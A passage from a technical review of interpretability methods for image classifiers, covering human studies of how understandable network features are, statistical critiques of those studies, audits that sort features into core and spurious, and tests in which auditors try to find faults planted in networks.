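| Locality | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |

Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's task performance is largely unrelated to how well people understand its features. They think locality helps because a small active region gives people something concrete to look at, while a diffuse one makes them guess what the active regions have in common. DINOv3 fits this explanation, since its training explicitly encourages local features and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. To explain the coarse-similarity result, the researchers suggest that people understand features better when the network groups things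 into broad categories as people do.

### Six networks are too few to rule out a trade-off

With six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. The correlation of −0.77 between scene labelling and plausibility therefore counts as no relationship, even though one of 0.82 counts as strong. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localizability is −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with either no trade-off or a severe one.

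There is some reason to expect a trade-off. Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and their automated score across 835 networks, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The study of six networks found almost the same correlation, −0.48. But the automated score has the elimination shortcut built in, so the larger study doesn't settle whether there is a trade-off.

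The contrast between accuracy and coarse similarity also depends on the choice of statistic. Colin and colleagues label their correlations as Spearman's, which compares rankings, but at least for these two properties, the published scores reproduce the correlations only with Pearson's formula, which uses the scores themselves. When the scores are ranked, localizability has a correlation of 0.77 with coarse similarity on THINGS and −0.75 with ImageNet accuracy, so the two relationships are about equally strong, and neither is significant. If CLIP and DINOv3, which are 0.1 points apart, swapped ranks, the correlations would weaken to 0.60 and −0.55.

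Testing many properties makes a few significant results likely by chance. The paper reports 33 correlations between the networks' properties and the three measures, counting two additional properties in its appendices. Seven are significant at the 5% level, but only the one between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a standard (Bonferroni) correction for 33 tests.

Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks give little statistical power and that locality and coarse similarity may rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate. They add that the gap between supervised networks and foundation models might shrink or reverse in larger models. They studied only the last layer of each network, so the ranking may differ in earlier layers. Because they used ImageNet photographs throughout and chose features by their importance to ImageNet's labels,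 the comparison may favour networks trained on object labels.

Colin and colleagues compare only network averages, but their data could provide a much stronger test of locality. They have heatmaps and clicks for 5,895 features, so they could check whether people locate the more local features better within each network. The single-neuron results of Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) are discouraging, because a sharp activation map did not predict which neurons people understood.

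### The results depend on RISE heatmaps

Participants see RISE heatmaps with the example images, and the researchers use the heatmaps to score clicks, calculate locality and decide where to crop images for plausibility. The locality index uses the heatmaps of the nine example images, and each click is scored against a different heatmap, but the same errors could affect both measures. If RISE produces noisy maps for a particular network, that network's features will look diffuse, participants will get poor guidance, and even a well-placed click may score badly. Locality and localizability would then be correlated even if local features were no easier to understand.

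The agreement score is less exposed to this problem because it compares only the written descriptions, although the people who wrote them had also seen the heatmaps. Its correlation with locality is 0.82, the weakest of the three.

The Hoyer index also ignores whether the active pixels are next to one another, so four scattered pixels score the same as four in a block. Colin and colleagues therefore also measured how well each heatmap compresses, since grouped activations make smaller files. Networks with more compressible heatmaps tended to score higher, but the relationship was significant only for agreement. They treat this result as incomplete evidence because a completely uniform heatmap also compresses well.

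Their main reply to concerns about RISE was to score the same clicks again using HSIC.

| Network | Localizability with RISE | Localizability with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

Colin and colleagues say that the broad order of the networks stays the same. ViT-B remains first, and SigLIP and DINOv2 remain the bottom two, but ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP, and ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.71, which is not significant with six networks. Some drop in the scores was likely, because participants had learned from RISE heatmaps where each feature fires. Even so, the size of ViT-B's advantage clearly depends on how the clicks are scored.

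### Plausibility depends on an outside model

Plausibility has a different weakness, since it measures how well a description matches the images according to CLIP, but not whether the description predicts the feature's activation. Colin and colleagues say that nobody can yet test a free-text description directly against these networks' features, so they use image-text similarity as a practical substitute.

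They repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images with text. Across the 4,470 descriptions, the new scores correlated with the original ones at between 0.70 and 0.91. ViT-S and ViT-B were the top two networks with all seven scoring models, and SigLIP was always last. The scores showed no sign of bias towards the scoring model's own features. SigLIP came last even when it was used for scoring, and CLIP was only third under its own scores. The ranking also held when they changed the crop size from 96 pixels to 64, 128 or 160.

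These checks make the plausibility results stronger evidence than the clicks for the claim that people describe the supervised networks' features better. However, all seven scoring models could share a bias. Colin and colleagues reply that the same model scores every network, so its biases affect them all equally. That is true only if the networks have similar kinds of features. If scoring models recognise "turtle" more easily than "fine diagonal ridges", a network with more texture features would score lower even if people described its features perfectly.

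### Training a network on human similarity judgments

The same group tested directly whether making a network more like people would make its features easier to understand, which correlations can't show. In an April workshop paper, *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) compared the ordinary DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on the NIGHTS similarity judgments. They used the same pointing task and analysed the answers of 119 people.

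| Network | Agreement with NIGHTS judgments | Localizability | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1 | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 with extra training | 95.5% | 86.8 | 77.0% |

The extra training made DINOv2 easier to understand, raising its localizability by 15.6 points to slightly above ViT-B's score in the main study, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 7 points.

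The workshop result fits poorly with the group's later conclusions, because NIGHTS measures fine similarity, which had no significant relationship with understanding in the main study. The group's short conference paper from August 2026, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre), reports the main study's pointing results for the six networks and again concludes that coarse similarity matters and fine similarity does not. Because it reuses those results, it adds no independent support for that conclusion.

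The findings may be compatible because the six networks barely differ in fine similarity. They matched between 83.5% and 87.8% of the NIGHTS judgments, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect, while the extra training raised the figure to 95.5%. Alternatively, the training may have helped by making features more local. Colin and colleagues noticed that the retrained network's features were much more confined to small areas and looked less visually rich. If locality helped people, other ways of making features more local might work as well, perhaps with less loss of accuracy. Results from one retrained network aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

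The workshop paper also used a more cautious statistical analysis, which accounted for differences in participants' skill and photographs' difficulty. Under that analysis, the difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not significant, even though their medians were 6.9 points apart. The main study had a similar number of people per network, about 40, but its test treats every click as independent. ViT-B's lead of about 6 points over CLIP and DINOv3 might therefore look less certain under the workshop paper's analysis.

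### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated the study, and the lead researcher's publications page at ELLIS Alicante, *Julien Colin*, still lists the main paper as under review. The closest human evidence from another group is the forced-choice study by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), whose results for newer networks are consistent with this study's.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that vision transformers usually score lower on its automated measures of interpretability, as do smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. So among convolutional networks, higher accuracy tends to come with higher interpretability scores, the opposite of a trade-off.

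*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects a vision network to a language model and checks whether the language model's dictionary features become active at the right image patches. DINOv2 consistently did better than CLIP on this test, although people located CLIP's features better than DINOv2's by 8.7 points. The two results are compatible because the automated test measures how accurately a network preserves local information, and a network could preserve it well even if people find the network's own dictionary features hard to recognise.

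People's scores also depend on the images used to show them the feature. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models used sets of synthetic images to describe 100 randomly chosen dictionary features. They rated images from a new generator, EnergyDPS, as clearer than those from MACO, which Colin and colleagues had used. This small pilot compared image generators rather than networks, but it suggests that better synthetic images might raise scores on the pointing and describing tasks.

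Repeating the main study would be fairly cheap. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $2.95, so 440 people cost about $1,300 before the website's fees, a small fraction of the cost of the large forced-choice study. A new study could add a group that sees examples of an unrelated feature, to measure how well people score just by clicking on the main object. It could also score the clicks with AttnLRP, which doesn't mask the image, to test how much of ViT-B's lead comes from RISE.

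## Audits that sort features into relevant and spurious

A network that recognises hummingbirds may have a feature that responds to bird feeders. Even after locating and describing this feature correctly, an auditor still has to judge whether the network should use it. A feature is core for a class if it responds to the object itself, and spurious if it responds to something that often appears with the object but isn't part of it. The judgment depends on the class as well as the feature, because a bird-feeder feature would be core for the class "bird feeder".

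### Salient ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had online workers judge whether neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-50 before the class scores were relevant or spurious. The researchers used a version of the network trained to resist tiny, misleading changes to its input, because people find the heatmaps and synthetic images from this version easier to interpret.

The layer has 2,048 neurons, so they made a shortlist for each class. They took the training images that the network assigned to class $i$, averaged the activation of each neuron $j$ over them, and multiplied the average by the weight that connects the neuron to the class score:

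$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

The class score is a weighted sum of these neurons plus a constant, so $IV$ is the neuron's average contribution to that score. Singla and Feizi kept the five neurons with the highest $IV$. An earlier method identifies neurons linked to the network's mistakes, but it misses a spurious feature that leads to the right answer on every available image.

Each judgment then followed the same steps:

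1. The worker saw the five images of the class that activated the neuron most, a heatmap for each, and copies altered to raise the neuron's activation.
2. A second panel described the class with its name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs.
3. The worker decided whether the highlighted property was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.
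4. Five workers judged each pair of neuron and class. If a majority chose "separate object" or "background", the feature counted as spurious for that class. If a majority chose "main object", it counted as core.

When a heatmap covers two things, altered copies of the image help show which one the neuron responds to. In one photograph, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but altering the photograph to raise the neuron's activation strengthened the wires.

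The workers judged 1,160 pairs from 232 classes and found 160 of them (14%) spurious. They found at least one spurious feature in 93 classes, and all five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to the other 768 classes, where workers found 468 of 3,840 pairs spurious. The published total for all 1,000 classes is 630 of 5,000, two more than the sum of the two rounds. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 workers took part in the second round and earned $0.10 per judgment, or about $8 an hour, which implies about 45 seconds per judgment.

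A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. If each worker is independently wrong about 10% of pairs, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, and about 9 of the 160 spurious labels are false alarms. If each worker is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time and false alarms rise to about 61, because there are so many core features to mislabel. An auditor who uses this method should therefore read the workers' reasons whenever the vote is three to two.

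### Using the labels to test other networks

For each class and judged neuron, Singla and Feizi next took the 65 images in the class that most activated the neuron, and used its activation maps to mark where the property appears. For each spurious feature, other workers compared the five images with the highest activation and the five with the lowest among these 65. A majority said that the heatmaps highlighted the same property in both groups for 152 of the 160 features (95%). In the extended dataset, a majority said so for 87% of spurious features and 96% of core ones.

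The marked regions make it possible to test any ImageNet classifier. For an image $x$ and a map $m$ with values from 0 to 1, Singla and Feizi added random noise $z$ to the marked region only:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The audit uses noise instead of black patches because ordinary classifiers are never trained on images with black patches. A network that relies on the object should lose little accuracy when noise covers spurious regions and much more when it covers core regions.

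For the class "drake", a male duck, an ordinary ResNet-50 was more sensitive to noise on spurious regions than on core regions. Noise with σ = 0.25 lowered its accuracy from 95.4% by at least 41.5 points when added to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when added to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head. Across all classes, four ordinary classifiers lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

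Singla and Feizi also report that in 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core region did. This comparison is lenient because it can pair the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core one. The drake result is stronger because it holds for every region they tested.

### Features that trigger the label on their own

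Using context is not always harmful, since people do it too. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore call a spurious feature harmful only if it is enough to produce the label when the object is absent.

They inspected directions instead of neurons. For class $k$, they multiplied each of the last layer's activations by its weight for the class, which gives a vector $\psi_k(x)$ whose entries add up to the class score, apart from a constant. They then found the perpendicular directions $v_l$ along which this vector varies most among the class's training images. With $\bar\psi_k$ for the average vector and $j$ counting the entries of each vector, direction $l$ contributes

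$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\sum_j v_{l,j}\,\big(\psi_{k,j}(x) - \bar\psi_{k,j}\big)$$

Suppose a class score gives two neurons a weight of 1 each, and an image's activations differ from the average by (3, 1), which raises the score by 4. A direction's contribution is the weight along it times the activation difference along it. The direction (0.6, 0.8) contributes 1.4 × 2.6 = 3.64, and the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) contributes 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. These contributions always add up to the whole change, so the auditor knows how much of it each direction explains.

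For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues made synthetic images for the 128 directions with the most variation, starting from plain grey. They kept the ten directions whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A researcher marked a direction as spurious if its synthetic image mainly showed something other than the object, its top five training images all showed that same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. The marking took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 directions marked as spurious, which left 322 in 233 classes.

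The researchers confirmed the findings with real photographs. They ranked 9 million from another collection by each direction's contribution and looked for ones that showed the suspected spurious feature but not the class object. Four classifiers labelled photographs of bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They also labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

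For 100 of the features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such photographs each and measured how well a classifier separates them from real examples of the class. A score of 0.8 means a random photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird score than a random photograph of a feeder 80% of the time. The network they had inspected scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a newer classifier, scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.910 after first training on a larger version of ImageNet. The larger version has separate classes for some of the confusing objects, including bird feeders.

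These scores don't measure how often feeders cause a classifier to make mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers got wrong. The inspected network was one of the four, and the researchers used its directions to rank the photographs, so its low score is partly a result of the selection.

One possible repair is to subtract the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class score. This raised the inspected network's result from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The first ConvNeXt-L improved much less, from 0.803 to 0.819.

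The audit found fewer spurious features than the 630 in the extended Salient ImageNet, but its criteria were stricter. It also found some that Salient ImageNet had missed, including the bird feeder. When Neuhaus and colleagues inspected Singla and Feizi's own network, they found that its five most important neurons for hummingbirds all responded most strongly to similar images, whereas the five main directions covered different groups of photographs.

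Both audits are now useful mainly as examples of method. They examined one older kind of convolutional network, and their lists describe ImageNet's photographs more than they describe current vision transformers.

### Sorting features automatically

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a way to sort neurons without workers. SemanticLens takes each neuron's top images, uses relevance propagation to crop them to the region that matters, and converts the crops to vectors with a model such as CLIP. The average of these vectors represents the neuron. The auditor lists the concepts the network should use and those it shouldn't, and CLIP converts these to vectors too. A neuron is valid if its vector is close to that of a concept on the first list, and spurious if it is close to one on the second. If it is close to neither, the neuron is "unexpected",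 and the auditor should look at it.

The medical example in SemanticLens is a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors use the ABCDE rule, which covers a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time. SemanticLens compares the network's neurons with this rule, and relevance scores show which neurons contributed to a particular diagnosis. The "unexpected" group is the main advance over TCAV, which tests a fixed list of concepts and does not examine the rest of the network.

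The averaging could hide a polysemantic neuron. If half its top images show irregular borders and half show rulers, the average lies between the two concepts and may not closely resemble either. The auditor also has to trust that the judging model is accurate about skin lesions. In vision transformers, SemanticLens crops the images using enlarged activation maps, so if a feature activates away from the image region that caused it, the crop could show the wrong region and lead to the wrong label.

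### Does the network use the feature or just the region?

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on a ConvNeXt classifier that identifies 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features by hand, including ones for landing gear, cockpits and rows of windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

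The first test blurred the patch where the feature fired, or a 3 by 3 block of patches around it, and compared the result with blurring a random part of the same photograph. The second test set the feature to zero inside the network. The table shows the average drop in the score for the correct class and how often the network's predicted class changed.

| Change | Drop in class score | Answer changed |
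|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 by 3 block around the feature's patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 by 3 block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

Blurring the regions that the features picked out did much more damage than blurring random ones. But setting the feature to zero at every position had only about 2% of the effect of blurring the larger block. Blurring also removes everything else in the block, such as the shape of the fuselage around the windows, and other features can still provide the evidence when one is set to zero. The tiny effect of setting the feature to zero at a single position is less informative, because the network averages 49 positions before it classifies the image.

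The comparison with random regions is also weaker than it looks, because some of those regions probably showed little of the plane. Sharma cropped the photographs to the aircraft, but a rectangle around an aircraft still contains a lot of sky and ground. Random regions on the aircraft itself would be a fairer control. All eight features also responded at least partly to aircraft structures, so the study tests whether relevant-looking features matter and provides little evidence about spurious ones.

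### Tests with a known answer

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how many faults the auditor missed. Some researchers solve this by planting a fault in a network and asking people to find it.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a network. One made it label photographs containing a fork as "cicada". They showed 1,000 people the pictures produced by one of nine tools, or by all nine, and asked them to pick the trigger (in this example, the fork) from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

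With the best single tool, people found the right answer 49% of the time. The leading tools included two that search for image patches that cause the wrong label, and SNAFUE, which looks for natural pictures with the same effect. The 2017 feature visualisation method was among the least successful. People did best when shown the output of all nine tools together, but the improvement over the best single tool was not statistically significant. No tool worked for faults triggered by the style of the whole image, such as a wood-grain texture.

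Casper and colleagues made a synthetic image for each of the ten neurons in the last hidden layer that most raised the wrong class's score. These images helped people less than images made for the class score itself. The researchers suggest that several neurons together detect a trigger, and that the images for individual neurons include a lot of irrelevant material.

They also gave 16 attribution methods photographs that contained the trigger. Most of them struggled to highlight it better than a simple edge detector.

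Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that RFLA-Gen2, an improved patch generator, beat the earlier record of 49%. Entrants in the competition also tried to identify four secret faults, triggered by spoons, carrots, chairs and potted plants.

| Tool | What it produces | Secret faults identified |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches that cause the wrong label | 4 of 4 |
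| TextCAVs | A ranked list of concepts in words | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Synthetic images for a class | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Reconstructed triggers, redrawn by an image generator | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Natural pictures that cause the wrong label | 1 of 4 |

Specialists made these guesses and could use any method they liked, so the results can't be compared with the 49%. The two tools with perfect scores also compared the faulty network with a sound one, which an auditor who has only the suspect network can't do. TextCAVs, for example, listed concepts that affected the faulty network's answers more than the sound network's.

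Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the network learns an unusually strong link between the trigger and the label. Denain and Steinhardt found in *Auditing Visualizations* (2022) that visualisation methods could detect networks with highly abnormal behaviour but did poorly on subtler problems.

### Knowing what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people would reject a faulty network. Their 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half had trained a model themselves, and some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings. An effective explanation tool should produce low ratings for the faulty network and high ratings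 for the sound one.

| Evidence shown | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradient heatmaps) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools is effective when people don't know what to look for. That seems slightly too harsh, since people without a warning rated the faulty network one point lower than the sound one when they had SmoothGrad or TCAV. But their median rating for the faulty network was still a neutral 3, which would not stop a hospital from using it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective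 for unknown signals.

The heatmaps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues added a visible tag to dog photographs and compared gradient heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the heatmaps scored 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a network that ignored it. An auditor would probably conclude from either heatmap that the network was using the tag.

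### Errors to expect and how to catch them

**An auditor can find the right region but name the wrong property.** "Bird feeder" is an incomplete name for the hummingbird feature. When Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million photographs for this feature, many of the top ones showed red flowers and no feeder. Hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers, so the feature may respond to those. An auditor can catch this error by ranking a large collection of photographs from outside the training set, then testing cases that separate the candidate properties, such as a feeder with no red parts and a red flower on its own.

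A network can detect a spurious feature, such as a hospital tag, without using it in the diagnosis. To test this, the auditor should set the feature that fires on the tag to zero, run the rest of the network and see whether the class score changes. If the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the auditor should compare the result with the SAE's unedited reconstruction, as in Sharma's study, so that reconstruction errors don't count as an effect. A small change doesn't show that the network ignores the tag, because related features may carry the same information. The auditor should therefore also run two more tests, setting the related features to zero as a group and adding the tag to images that lack it. If neither test changes the answers, the network probably isn't using the tag.

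A shortlist based on average importance can miss a feature that matters a great deal in a few images. For example, bird feeders are visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs. If the feeder feature adds 6 to the class score in those photographs and nothing in the rest, its average contribution is 0.9. A feature that adds 1 in every photograph would rank above it, and five such features would fill a shortlist of five and leave it out. To check, the auditor can set all the shortlisted features to zero at once. If the network still gives the same answers, features outside the shortlist are enough to produce them.

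Some spurious signals have no specific location to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps and TCAV both struggled to detect reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to test for it. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race. The auditor has to test the network's answers directly for such signals, by changing the suspected signal in otherwise identical images or by using images from a new source. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that worked poorly at other hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Comparing its accuracy across hospitals would reveal a problem even if the auditor never found the feature responsible.
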